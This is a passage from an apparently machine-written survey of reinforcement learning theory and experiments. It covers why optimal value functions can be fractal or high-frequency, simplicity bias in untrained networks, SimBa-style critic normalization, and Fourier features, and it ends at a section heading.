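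With $H=4$, the discount factor is 0.75, the fee is 0.21, and action 1 adds a 1 in the fourth place. An optimal agent that starts at 0.10010100 proceeds as follows:

| Step | State in binary | Fifth digit | Best action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10010100 | 0 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.0011100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.011100 | 0 | 1 | −0.21 |
| 4 | 0.11110 | 0 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.1111 | 0 | 1 | 0.79 |

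At step 1, action 0 leads to 0.0010100 and action 1 leads to 0.0011100. The extra 1 reaches the front at step 5, where it earns a reward worth $0.75^4$, or 0.32, at step 1. That is more than the fee, so action 1 is better by about 0.11.

At step 2 the fifth digit is 1. Adding 1 there would turn it into 0 and carry a 1 to the left. At best, the carry changes 0001 into 0010 and brings one reward forward by a step, which is worth only half the fee. The first four digits are already moving to the front, and the agent can deal with the sixth and later digits when they reach fifth place. The best action therefore depends only on digit $H+1$. It is action 1 if that digit is 0, and action 0 if that digit is 1.

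As $s$ increases from 0 to 1, the fifth digit changes every 1/32, so the optimal policy has 32 pieces. In general it has $2^{H+1}$ pieces, or about $2.5\times10^{30}$ when $\gamma=0.99$ and therefore $H=100$.

Writing $s_i$ for digit $i$, the optimal value function is

$$V^*(s)=\sum_{i\le H}\gamma^{i-1}s_i+\sum_{i>H}\gamma^{i-1}\left(1-\frac{2(1-s_i)}{H-1}\right).$$

The first sum is the reward from digits that are too near the front to improve. Each later digit earns a reward of 1 when it reaches the front, minus the fee if the agent had to change it from 0. After discounting, the fee is $2/(H-1)$ of that reward's value. Changing a later digit $i$ moves the state by $2^{-i}$ and the value by an amount proportional to $\gamma^i$. With $\gamma=0.75$, moving to the next digit halves the change in the state but reduces the change in value by only a quarter, so the slope between the two states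 grows by half. The slope grows without limit for later digits, and the same pattern repeats at every scale, so the value function is a fractal with no derivative anywhere.

However, the formula is linear in the digits, so if the agent observed each digit as a separate input, a linear function would give the exact values and the optimal policy would need only one input. The optimal policy also has a very short description, and is intricate only as a function of the single number that the network receives.

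### What a policy with few pieces can earn

Dong and colleagues prove that, for long horizons $H$, no simple policy in this problem earns nearly as much as the optimal one, which does not follow from the optimum being intricate. Any piecewise linear policy that earns at least 92% of the optimal return needs at least on the order of $e^{cH}/H$ pieces, for some constant $c>0$.

The proof divides the states into $2^H$ equal intervals. Digit $H+1$ is 0 in one half of each interval and 1 in the other, so a policy that takes the same action throughout an interval is wrong in half of it. If digit $H$ is 1, each wrong action loses at least 0.366, so the average loss over the interval is at least 0.183. Digit $H$ is 1 in half of the intervals. Doubling also keeps the agent's states spread almost evenly, so a policy with few pieces cannot avoid these intervals. It loses about 0.09 per step, while the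 optimal policy earns at most 1.

The numbers in this proof require $H$ above 500, or a discount factor above 0.998. The loss is also limited, because an agent that always takes action 0 has a 1 in front half the time, which for large $H$ already earns about 73% of the optimum. Training on this reward would therefore produce an agent that does fairly well but does not realize the reward function.

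A two-layer ReLU network with $n$ hidden units has at most $n+1$ pieces on a one-dimensional input, so it would need exponentially many units to represent the Q-function, as would a network with any fixed number of layers. Deeper networks can avoid this because a network with $L$ layers of $n$ units can have up to $(n+1)^L$ pieces. Dong and colleagues built a network with about $H$ layers that can represent the Q-function by imitating repeated value updates, but found it hard to train even on a small problem.

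### Stretching turns slow waves into fast ones

A simpler case shows where the fine detail comes from. Suppose the agent can only shift the digits, and the reward is a single slow wave, $\sin(2\pi s)$. After $t$ steps the state is $2^ts$, apart from a whole number that makes no difference to the wave, so

$$V(s)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\sin(2\pi\cdot2^ts).$$

The reward $t$ steps ahead is a wave of frequency $2^t$ in the current state, and only discounting makes it smaller. The wave of frequency 1,024 has an amplitude of 0.001 at $\gamma=0.5$ and 0.90 at $\gamma=0.99$. If training time grows as the square of the frequency, as Basri and colleagues found for inputs on a circle, a network needs about a million times as many training steps to learn this wave as to learn the wave of frequency 1.

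Yang and colleagues measured the same effect in randomly generated problems. Each problem used this sine reward and gave each action random piecewise linear dynamics with 10 kinks. They averaged the spectrum of the optimal value function over the problems. As the horizon grew, more of the value function lay at high frequencies. With the horizon fixed at 200, raising the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.99 also flattened the spectrum. The reward never changed, so a reward function's spectrum alone does not determine how hard its value function is to fit.

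Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, give a general condition. Suppose that, under a fixed policy, each step multiplies the distance between nearby states by at most $L$, and that the slope of the reward is bounded. If $L<1/\gamma$, the slope of the value function is bounded as well. If $L>1/\gamma$, their guarantee is only that states a distance $d$ apart differ in value by at most a constant times $d^\beta$, where

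$$\beta=\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{\ln L}.$$

For doubling at $\gamma=0.99$, $\beta$ is about 0.015, so bringing two states a million times closer together lowers the bound by only 18%. According to *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the total reward as a function of the policy has a corresponding threshold, beyond which a single policy update can change the return substantially.

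At $\gamma=0.99$ the threshold is a stretch of only about 1% per step. A small tilt in an uncontrolled, one-metre upright pendulum grows by about 17% in 0.05 seconds. But a policy that holds the pendulum upright removes this growth, so whether a task crosses the threshold depends on the policy as well as the physics.

Noise counteracts the stretching. Harder and Peitz prove that if the reward is bounded and differentiable, adding a little Gaussian noise to the state at every step makes the value function differentiable. In the sine example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 halves the wave of frequency 16 and nearly eliminates the wave of frequency 64. An environment with even slight randomness may therefore have a much smoother value function than its deterministic version.

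### Random dynamics and planning ahead

Dong and colleagues also examined whether similar complexity arises without careful design. They generated 1,000 problems with 10 steps, a reward equal to the state and random dynamics with three straight pieces per action. In 8.6% of them, the optimal policy had more than 100 pieces. When they designed the dynamics to zigzag more, 68.7% of the problems had optimal policies with more than 1,000 pieces. Such policies therefore occur beyond a single finely tuned example, though the percentages depend entirely on how the researchers generated the dynamics.

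One of the zigzag problems has an optimal policy with 765 pieces and an optimal Q-function with about 40,000. DQN, the deep Q-learning algorithm, did not find a near-optimal policy for it, even with 16,384 hidden units and a million trajectories. Two algorithms that learned a model of the environment and used it to train a policy network also failed.

Planning at test time worked much better. The agent used a learned model of the dynamics to simulate sequences of $k$ actions, added up the predicted rewards along each, and used the Q-network only to value the final state. With $k=3$ and a Q-network of just 64 hidden units, it achieved a near-optimal return. The dynamics model does part of the stretching, so the network can represent a coarser function. In the binary-shift problem, $k$ steps of planning reduce the number of pieces the Q-function needs from about $2^{H+1}$ to $2^{H-k+1}$, or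 from 32 to 8 when $H=4$ and $k=2$. Planning takes more computing time, however, because with two actions to choose from at each step, there are $2^k$ sequences to try.

DQN may have failed to find a Q-function that gives the optimal policy even though its network could represent one. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to networks that are too small to represent the solution. But by their own formula for counting pieces, a two-layer network with 16,384 units can have 16,385 pieces, which is more than enough for some Q-function whose highest-valued actions form the 765-piece optimal policy.

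### Too small, too few steps or too little data

Yang and colleagues separated these explanations on a toy problem adapted from Dong and colleagues. They divided the state space into 1,000 bins and recorded the result of both actions in each, so the data covered the whole space. They first trained a four-layer network with 400 units per layer by fitted Q-iteration, a form of Q-learning that can work from a fixed set of transitions. After 400 passes through the data, the network fitted the optimal value function poorly.

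To rule out the moving targets of TD learning as the cause, they trained the same four-layer network directly on the true optimal values. It still underfit after 400 passes (4,000 gradient steps at 200 transitions per batch), as did a twelve-layer network, but it fitted well after 2,000 passes (20,000 steps). The four-layer network could therefore represent the function and had enough data, but it needed more training steps. Fourier features gave a good fit within 400 passes, which supports the same explanation.

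A network of unlimited size can also fail on the binary-shift problem for lack of data. Dong and colleagues considered an agent that is given the exact optimal Q-values of every state it visits. The agent fits an infinitely wide two-layer network to these values, choosing the one with the smallest parameters among those that fit equally well. They prove that with $n$ data points this network has at most $32n+1$ active units. Because the network has so few pieces, the agent needs exponentially many data points to earn 99% of the optimum.

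The preference for small parameters is itself a simplicity bias. It makes the network learn a function with few bends between visited states, where the true function has many. Longer training was enough in the toy problem of Yang and colleagues, but it would not help this agent, because the agent already fits all its data perfectly.

### Intricate values with simple policies

In the binary-shift problem, both the value function and the policy are intricate. The gambler's problem, a standard textbook exercise, has an equally intricate value function but a very simple optimal policy. A gambler with capital $s$ wants to reach 1 and may bet any amount up to the smaller of $s$ and $1-s$. The reward is 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise. If each bet wins with probability 0.4 and there is no discounting, the value of $s=1/2$ is 0.4. The value of 1/4 is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, and the value of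 3/4 is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.64.

In *The Gambler's Problem and Beyond*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2020) derived the exact value function of the gambler's problem and showed that it is a fractal. Without discounting, it rises from 0 to 1 although its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Yet one optimal policy is to bet $\min\{s,1-s\}$, a function with two straight pieces. A policy network could represent this function with a few units.

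A neural network can easily approximate this value function roughly, so Wang and colleagues' conclusion that a network cannot obtain it is true only of an exact representation. The function never decreases and rises by only 1 in total, so a staircase with $N$ equal steps can approximate it with an average error of at most $1/N$. With a win probability of 0.4 and no discounting, even a straight line from 0 to 1 has an average error of 0.1. A fractal value function is a serious obstacle only when its fine detail is large enough to change which action looks best, as it is in the binary-shift problem.

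In *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) constructed a problem that stays difficult for some function classes even if the agent observes separate digits. The state is a string of $n$ zeros and ones, each action flips two digits, and only the all-zero string gives a reward. The agent can reach that string only if the number of ones is even, so flipping any single digit changes whether the state's value is zero. Zhu and colleagues prove that logic circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size cannot compute the optimal Q-function, although such circuits can compute the rewards and transitions.

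This bound does not apply to neural networks, because a network can add up its inputs. The value depends only on the number of ones, so one hidden layer of about $n$ ReLU units can represent it as a zigzag function of that number. The optimal policy is also simple, since it flips two ones.

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, obtained results that do cover neural networks. They constructed one class of problems based on computing the output of a logic circuit. Networks of fixed depth and polynomial size can represent the optimal policy for these problems but, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, not the optimal value function. In another class, based on hard logic puzzles, such networks can represent neither. The policy can therefore be much simpler than the value function, but it isn't always.

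Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, trained agents on four chaotic tasks, where tiny differences between states grow exponentially. In two of them, the agent had to stabilize a simple chaotic equation. In the other two, a swimmer too weak to head straight for its goal had to use swirling currents to reach it. PPO, a policy-gradient method, converged in about a fifth of the time two Q-learning algorithms took, and its best return was at least as high as theirs in every task except one of the equation tasks. Rudd-Jones and colleagues suggest that PPO's random actions average out the jagged values, much as noise in the environment would. Policies also became more regular with training, and in the equation tasks the agents suppressed the chaos, so an intricate value function at the start of training may matter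 less once the policy changes.

### Evidence from standard tasks

Researchers can use a constructed problem to prove that a simple reward can have a value function that a given network cannot fit, and to identify the cause, such as dynamics that amplify small differences between states combined with a high discount factor. A constructed problem does not show how often this happens in practice. Zhu and colleagues call the class of problems that Dong and colleagues studied restrictive, and standard tasks give only indirect evidence.

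Mountain Car is one of the few standard tasks whose value function is easy to plot, because its state consists only of the car's position and velocity. The function has sharp edges where the car just fails to reach the top and needs another swing. Yang and colleagues computed the true values with a tabular method and plotted them beside the estimates of four networks after 2,000 passes: ReLU networks with four and eight layers, a four-layer tanh network and a four-layer network with Fourier features. They present the plots as an illustration and report no returns for these networks, so readers cannot tell from the comparison whether errors in the values led to worse performance.

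Zhu and colleagues compared approximation errors on robot control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Networks approximated the transitions and rewards consistently better than they approximated the optimal Q-function. This agrees with the constructed examples, but training difficulties could produce the same gap even if the networks were large enough to represent the Q-function.

Dong and colleagues looked for a realistic environment in which a sufficiently large network could not represent the optimal Q-function, and report that they found none. They tried environments including a humanoid robot with varying goals, a robot hand that turns a cube and several arm-manipulation tasks. With enough samples, an ordinary actor-critic algorithm learned Q-functions and policies that matched the best known performance. Planning a few steps ahead sped up learning in these environments but did not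 improve performance after training had converged. This is what one would expect if the networks were large enough but slow to train. However, the best known performance may still be below the optimum, so these experiments would not have revealed a limit shared by all current methods.

In *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes*, Jentzen, Kleinberg and Kruse (2025) prove that networks can approximate optimal Q-functions to an average error of $\varepsilon$ with a number of parameters that grows at most polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$ and the number of state dimensions $d$.

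The proof assumes a finite set of actions, a bounded reward with bounded slope, and rewards and transitions that modest networks can approximate. It also assumes that each transition stretches distances by a factor of less than $1/\gamma$, the same threshold that Harder and Peitz found for smooth value functions. The binary-shift problem violates this assumption, since it doubles small distances and its discount factor is above 1/2.

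Jentzen and colleagues also hold the discount factor fixed while the dimension increases, whereas Dong and colleagues keep the problem one-dimensional and lengthen the horizon. A small average error can still reverse the ranking of two actions with nearly equal values. The theorem of Jentzen and colleagues establishes only that a suitable network exists, and gradient descent may need more steps to find it than the agent's training allows, as it did in the toy problem of Yang and colleagues.

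## What untrained networks compute, and whether it predicts learning

A network computes a function even before training, because its parameters start at random values. If that function is nearly always simple, part of the bias toward simple functions comes from the network's design and not from gradient descent. Some researchers also use the complexity of untrained networks, including the critic networks of reinforcement learning agents, to predict how well networks will perform after training.

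### Drawing functions at random

To see what a network design computes before training, researchers draw all its parameters at random, run the network on a fixed set of inputs, and measure the complexity of the outputs. Repeating this many times shows which functions the design tends to produce.

Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3\times10^{38}$, that map them to a yes-or-no output. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* sampled up to ten billion sets of parameters for a ReLU network with these inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. If all functions were equally likely, the sample would almost certainly contain no repeats. Some functions kept recurring, and the function of rank $r$ had a probability of about $1/(89r)$, which gives the most common one about 1% of all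 draws. The frequent functions were all easy to compress. Extrapolating this law to the rarest function gives probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude, though a sample of that size can only show about ten of them.

This agrees with a bound from information theory,

$$P(f)\le2^{-aK(f)+b},$$

where $K(f)$ is the approximate description length of $f$ in bits, and $a$ and $b$ depend on the network but not on $f$. A complex function therefore cannot be common. The bound does allow a simple function to be rare.

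*Neural Redshift* applied the method to networks with two continuous inputs between −1 and 1, and found that the complexity of the functions depended on the network's design. ReLU networks produced low-frequency functions at any depth and with weights of any size. With tanh, sine or Gaussian units, complexity rose sharply with both depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity close to the minimum at any depth. Layer normalization, which shifts and rescales the values in a layer to mean 0 and variance 1, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity. Network width had no effect.

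The researchers also built a network with no preference among frequencies, a sum of sine waves with random coefficients. Its untrained functions looked like white noise, and it was practically useless after training. Low complexity is therefore a feature of popular designs, and engineers can change it, for instance by using Fourier features to push the network toward higher frequencies.

### From random functions to trained ones

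The strongest evidence that this bias affects learning comes from an experiment in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that changed the bias while keeping the architecture fixed. The researchers used ten-layer tanh networks on the same seven-input problem and varied the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8. Larger weights weakened the bias toward simple functions. The researchers then trained each network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors on them, and tested it on the other 64.

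About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random would get half of the remaining inputs wrong. Networks with small initial weights did much better than this on simple targets, and clearly better than networks with large initial weights. On very complex targets, both kinds did poorly.

The weakly biased network still strongly favoured simple functions. The researchers estimate that its simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. This was not enough to offset the greater number of complex functions, since the number of functions with a description of $K$ bits grows as $2^K$. If the probability of each function falls as $2^{-K}$, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If it falls as $2^{-0.8K}$, functions of 120 bits are collectively about a million times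 as likely as functions of 20 bits.

The distribution of random functions also predicted the results of training. The researchers multiplied each complexity level's share of the random draws by $(1-\epsilon)^m$, the chance that a function with error rate $\epsilon$ fits $m$ training examples, taking $\epsilon$ from the functions closest to the target at that level. The product closely matched the complexity of the functions that gradient descent found. On two standard image datasets, which were too large for the full calculation, networks with larger initial weights were also more complex before training and made more errors after it.

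A bias toward simple functions is harmful when the target is complex. In another *Neural Redshift* experiment, networks received a list of integers from 0 to 15 and had to predict the remainder when their sum was divided by 10, 7 or 4. A smaller divisor makes the remainder cycle faster as the sum grows. ReLU networks learned the task only for 10. For 7 and 4, they fitted the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions when the researchers multiplied the input to each unit by a suitable constant. The best constant was larger for faster-changing targets.

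The function at the start of training does not seem to cause these differences. When a simplicity-biased network started from parameters that computed a complex function, gradient descent still did not arrive at a complex solution. The researchers conclude that the design shapes both the untrained function and the trained one. If so, a simplicity score measured before training reflects the design, and other effects of that design could explain its success. The experiments also covered only supervised problems, where the targets stay fixed.

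### SimBa's simplicity score

*SimBa* uses the same measurement to design networks for reinforcement learning. Complexity is again the average frequency, weighted by the strength $\tilde f(k)$ of each frequency $k$,

$$c(f)=\frac{\sum_k k\,\tilde f(k)}{\sum_k\tilde f(k)},$$

and the simplicity score of a design is the average of $1/c(f)$ over random initializations. A design whose functions have an average frequency of 2 scores 0.5, and one with an average frequency of 10 scores 0.1. The researchers drew 100 initializations of each design and recorded its output at 90,000 points, a grid of 300 by 300 that covers two inputs from −100 to 100.

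The SimBa network has three components:

- Observation normalization subtracts a running mean from each coordinate of the observation and divides by a running standard deviation.
- Residual blocks each apply layer normalization and a small ReLU network, then add the result to the block's input. This leaves a linear path through the whole network.
- A final layer normalization keeps the values on a constant scale before the output layer.

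The main tests used soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic algorithm that also rewards the policy for staying random, to train simulated humanoids and dogs to move. Returns on these tasks go up to 1,000. After a million steps, adding residual connections to a plain network had raised the average return by about 50 points, adding layer normalization by about 150, and using the full design by about 550. The simplicity scores also rose, and the full design scored higher than either component alone.

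On three humanoid tasks, the researchers widened the actor and critic from a combined 0.1 million parameters to 17 million. The plain agent got worse as it grew, while the SimBa agent kept improving. SimBa's design also raised the score of DDPG, an older actor-critic algorithm, by about 480 points and that of TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model, by about 170. Its advantage was larger on tasks with more observation coordinates, where the researchers suspect overfitting is worse.

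In further tests, most of the benefit of larger networks came from enlarging the critic, while enlarging the actor tended to lower the return. The researchers suggest that the actor's target may be simpler than the critic's, as it is in the gambler's problem.

### Problems with the score

SimBa clearly improves returns, but the evidence that it does so by making functions simpler is much weaker. The simplicity score is computed on a two-dimensional grid of 90,000 points. After observation normalization, most coordinates lie between −3 and 3, but only about 81 grid points have both coordinates in that range, so the score mostly describes the network's behaviour on inputs the agent will hardly ever see. The humanoid and dog tasks also have far more than two observation coordinates.

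Observation normalization is a counterexample, because removing it from the full design substantially lowered the return but raised the simplicity score. The researchers suspect that a score measured on a uniform grid misses the benefit of normalization, which adapts to the uneven inputs of a real task. That is plausible, but if the grid gives a misleading score for one component, it may do so for the others too.

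Across all 12 designs in the study, the correlation between simplicity score and return was 0.54. If the designs were independent, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 7% of the time, but eight of them are partial versions of SimBa. Among the designs with observation normalization, the correlation was 0.79, but this subset leaves out cases where the score was already known to predict return poorly.

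The score alone also does not explain why the plain agent got worse with size. *Neural Redshift* found that width has no effect on the complexity of untrained networks, so a plain network with 17 million parameters should start out about as simple as one with 0.1 million. Something else must change as the network grows, such as its tendency to overfit or the stability of its training. The score may not explain the effect of depth either. *SimBa* suggests that widening the critic worked better than deepening it because extra layers weaken the simplicity bias, but *Neural Redshift* found that residual connections keep complexity low at any depth.

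Normalization also changes training in other ways. The SimBa paper reports that plain networks developed many dormant units, whose output stays near zero, and very large internal values. Both are signs of plasticity loss, in which a network gradually becomes unable to learn from new data. SimBa networks largely avoided both problems, which could explain their higher returns even if the functions they learned were no simpler.

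Layer normalization also affects the size of the training steps. If a normalization follows a layer, multiplying the layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged but makes the gradient for those weights 10 times smaller. A step of plain gradient descent then changes the weights by a hundredth as much relative to their size. So as weights grow during training, a normalized layer learns more slowly, whatever the frequency of its target.

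### How later work explains the gains

SimBa's successor, SimbaV2, relies on an explanation of this kind. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) replaces layer normalization with a step that scales each layer's output to length 1, and rescales the weights in the same way after every update. The critic predicts a probability distribution over returns instead of a single number, and the algorithm rescales rewards to keep the targets in a steady range.

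To explain the results, Lee and colleagues tracked the sizes of the critic's activations, weights and gradients, and the ratio of gradient size to weight size. In SimBa these quantities drifted during training, and the ratio rose in the early layers while it fell in the output layers. In SimbaV2 they stayed stable. SimbaV2's average normalized score over 57 tasks was 0.892, compared with 0.780 for SimBa, and Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to stable optimization.

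Most of the improvement came from tasks other than the humanoid and dog tasks, whose average return rose only from 706 to 729. Removing reward rescaling lowered the overall score from 0.892 to 0.852. Reward rescaling cannot affect what an untrained network computes, so at least this part of the gain does not come from simplicity at initialization.

*XQC* (2025) attributes similar gains to better conditioning, meaning that the loss has more similar curvature in different directions of parameter space. A badly conditioned network learns much faster along some directions than others. The study found that combining batch normalization (which normalizes each unit across a batch of examples), weight normalization and a loss based on return distributions greatly improved the conditioning of critics.

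This explanation may even imply the opposite of SimBa's. For a squared-error loss and a nearly fixed kernel, the main curvatures of the loss are proportional to the kernel's eigenvalues, which set how fast the network learns each pattern. Better conditioning makes these speeds more similar, so it weakens spectral bias during training. A design could therefore start from a simpler function and still learn fine detail sooner.

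Other studies of critics also find that normalization often matters, but they give different reasons. In *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), layer normalization helped more than any other change to the critic's architecture. The study links this to plasticity and less overestimation of values. It also found that no architecture alone made very large critics work well.

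*What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studied agents that learn a correction to an existing policy. Without normalization, the critic failed almost completely on a peg-insertion task. Layer normalization and SimbaV2's length normalization both solved the problem about equally well. The researchers conclude that normalization corrects a scale mismatch, and that the choice of method matters less.

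*Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes SimBa as simplicity-biased, but attributes the failure of large critics to overfitting, plasticity loss and unstable optimization.

Normalizing the critic does not always raise returns. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) tested layer normalization and four other ways of regularizing the critic in agents with small actors. Many of them reduced the underestimation of values, but they did little to improve performance.

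Layer normalization raises SimBa's simplicity score, but *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing $|Q|$ Is Not* (2026) found a case where it lowered the return. The researchers trained 32 pairs of SAC agents on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. The agents in each pair shared a random seed, but only one had a layer-normalized critic. A warning rule for diverging value estimates flagged 17 of the plain runs and none of the normalized ones. In the 15 pairs without a warning, the agents with normalized critics ended at about a third of the plain agents' return. The runs lasted only 80,000 steps, so the agents with normalized critics may simply have been learning more slowly.

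### Controlling complexity during training

A more direct test would change the complexity of a critic during training and see what happens to the return. Garbers (2026), in *Gauging, Measuring, and Controlling Critic Complexity in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, attempted this with a measure based on the critic's weights. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values $\sigma_i$. With $p_i=\sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$, the rank entropy of the matrix is

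$$H(W)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

It is high when many directions contribute and low when a few dominate.

Rank entropy does not measure frequency. Multiplying all the weights by 10 leaves the entropy unchanged but makes the function of a tanh network far more complex. A first layer that uses only one direction of the input has the lowest possible entropy, but the network can still compute a rapid zigzag along that direction.

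Garbers first compared 360 runs of two algorithms on two tasks, Pendulum and HalfCheetah. For TD3, an actor-critic algorithm that uses two critics to limit overestimation, runs with lower final entropy tended to have higher returns, with rank correlations of −0.67 and −0.65. For PPO, the correlations were 0.03 and −0.21. The runs also differed in learning rate, weight decay and initial weight size, any of which could affect both entropy and return.

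The second experiment added a penalty on rank entropy to the critic's loss. On Pendulum, the penalty reduced the entropy of TD3's critics from 2.23 to 1.76, but the average return was −1,334 at every penalty strength. Good agents score about −140 on this task, so these agents had apparently learned very little, and the result is weak evidence about critics that work.

The paper's data do not support the large improvement in return that its conclusion reports for TD3 on HalfCheetah. Over two runs each, the average return was −789 (standard error 235) without the penalty and −712 with the best setting. At that setting, entropy fell by only 0.4%. On two further tasks, the penalty reduced entropy without improving the return. The experiment shows that a penalty can control this property of a critic's weights, but not that simpler critics lead to better policies.

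### Random policies

Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, tested untrained policies with randomly drawn parameters on five classic control tasks. They used three small designs: a linear policy, a network with one hidden layer of four tanh units, and a network with two such layers. For each design and task, they drew 10,000 policies and ran each for 20 episodes.

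Most policies scored poorly in every task, but the scores of the rest differed greatly between tasks. In CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, more than 3% of the linear policies solved the task, so random guessing would find one in about 33 tries on average. In Pendulum, the best of the 10,000 policies with two hidden layers scored −635, far below the −140 of a good agent.

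Mountain Car has a large plateau, where nearly all random policies scored −200 because they never reached the top. Each step loses one point, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Linear policies, the simplest class, are enough for some tasks, but none reached the top in the version with continuous actions. The best policy with two hidden layers scored 96 in that version, above the 90 that counts as a solution.

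Oller and colleagues measure a task's difficulty by the share of random policies that do well on it. This share measures how much of the parameter space leads to good behaviour, much as the experiments with binary inputs measured how much of it leads to each function. Oller and colleagues leave open how well this share predicts the performance of actual learning algorithms. But gradual improvement is difficult on a plateau, where small changes to a poor policy do not change its score.

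There is some reason to expect that untrained policies tend to repeat one action. With binary observations and two actions, a deterministic policy is a function with a yes-or-no output. *Neural Redshift* cites earlier findings that random networks of this kind favour low-entropy functions, which give the same answer for most inputs. The paper also reports a test in which an untrained GPT-2, a language model, started from one random token and added the most likely next token 100 times. The resulting sequences were relatively easy to compress, which the paper suggests could explain why language models tend to repeat themselves.

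Oller and colleagues recorded returns, not actions, but a calculation for Mountain Car shows how repetition can arise. At the bottom of the valley the car's position is about −0.5, and its speed never exceeds 0.07. Ignoring the option of not pushing, a random linear policy pushes right when $ax+bv>0$, where $x$ is the position, $v$ is the velocity, and $a$ and $b$ are drawn independently from the same normal distribution. The velocity can affect this choice at the bottom only if $0.07|b|>0.5|a|$, which is true of about 9% of policies. The other 91% push the same way there whichever way the car is moving, so they cannot rock it up the hill.

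Adding a random bias term reduces the 9% to about 4%. This agrees with Oller and colleagues' finding that policies without bias terms generally did better. Among linear policies in Mountain Car, the 99.9th-percentile score was −144 without bias terms and −200 with them.

The repetition in this example comes as much from the scale of the observations as from the network. If the agent standardized position and velocity, as SimBa does, both would influence the choice about equally. A linear policy without a bias term would then take each action about half the time for observations spread symmetrically around zero. Many algorithms also sample actions from the policy's probabilities. With a nearly constant network, these probabilities are nearly the same in every state, so the agent's actions vary but hardly depend on what it observes, and training won't change this if the reward provides no signal.

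## Benchmark tests of Fourier features

Fourier features let researchers directly change a network's bias toward low frequencies by feeding it sines and cosines of its input. Several groups report that reinforcement learning agents learn faster with Fourier features on many standard tasks, but they disagree about why. Some argue that ordinary value networks are too smooth and that Fourier features supply the missing detail. Others argue that these networks are not smooth enough because they fit noise in their training targets, which Fourier features filter out.

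### How the bandwidth sets the reach of an update

The usual method replaces the first layer of the network with

$$\sin(Wx+b),$$

where $x$ is the input, $W$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ is a list of offsets. Each row of $W$ produces one wave, and larger weights make the wave oscillate faster as the input changes. Yang and colleagues draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\pi\beta/d$, where $\beta$ is the bandwidth and $d$ is the number of input coordinates. Training then adjusts $W$ and $b$ along with the rest of the network, so the bandwidth fixes only the starting frequencies. The later layers are ordinary ReLU layers.

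Li and Pathak (2021), in *Functional Regularization for Reinforcement Learning via Learned Fourier Features*, use a variant that passes on the sine, the cosine and the raw input. They derive the kernel of a simplified two-layer version whose inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1. If the first-layer weights have standard deviation $\sigma$, the kernel entry for two inputs a distance $D$ apart is

$$k=\left(2-\frac{D^2}{2}\right)e^{-\sigma^2D^2/2}.$$

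For two inputs 0.1 apart, the formula gives the following values, all divided by 2, which is the entry of each input with itself:

| Spread of weights $\sigma$ | Effect of a step on the neighbour | Rate for equal errors | Rate for opposite errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 1.61 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

With $\sigma=1$, a training step that raises the value of one input by 1 raises its neighbour's value by 0.99. The network quickly corrects an error that the two inputs share, but learns a difference between them very slowly. With $\sigma=10$, it learns the difference about 50 times faster. With $\sigma=30$, the neighbour's value hardly changes, so the network learns each value almost separately, and experience in one state helps little in a neighbouring state.

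At the other extreme, when $\sigma$ is close to zero, the kernel is approximately $1+x\cdot x'$, which is the kernel of linear regression with a constant term. A network with a very low bandwidth therefore begins by fitting constants and linear trends.

Konidaris, Osentoski and Thomas brought Fourier features into reinforcement learning in 2011. Their value functions were weighted sums of fixed cosines, without a neural network. In *Fourier Features in Reinforcement Learning with Neural Networks*, Brellmann, Filliat and Frehse (2023) point out that the number of features in this scheme grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The scheme has one cosine for every combination of frequencies, so $n$ variables with frequencies from 0 to $m$ need $(m+1)^n$ features. With $m=5$, that is 1,296 features for the four variables of CartPole and about 17 trillion for the 17 variables of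 a simulated cheetah. In 2020 Tancik and colleagues used a fixed set of randomly drawn waves for graphics problems, such as training networks to map a position in an image to a colour. Plain networks blurred the images, and waves with a large enough spread of weights restored the fine detail.

### The case for underfitting

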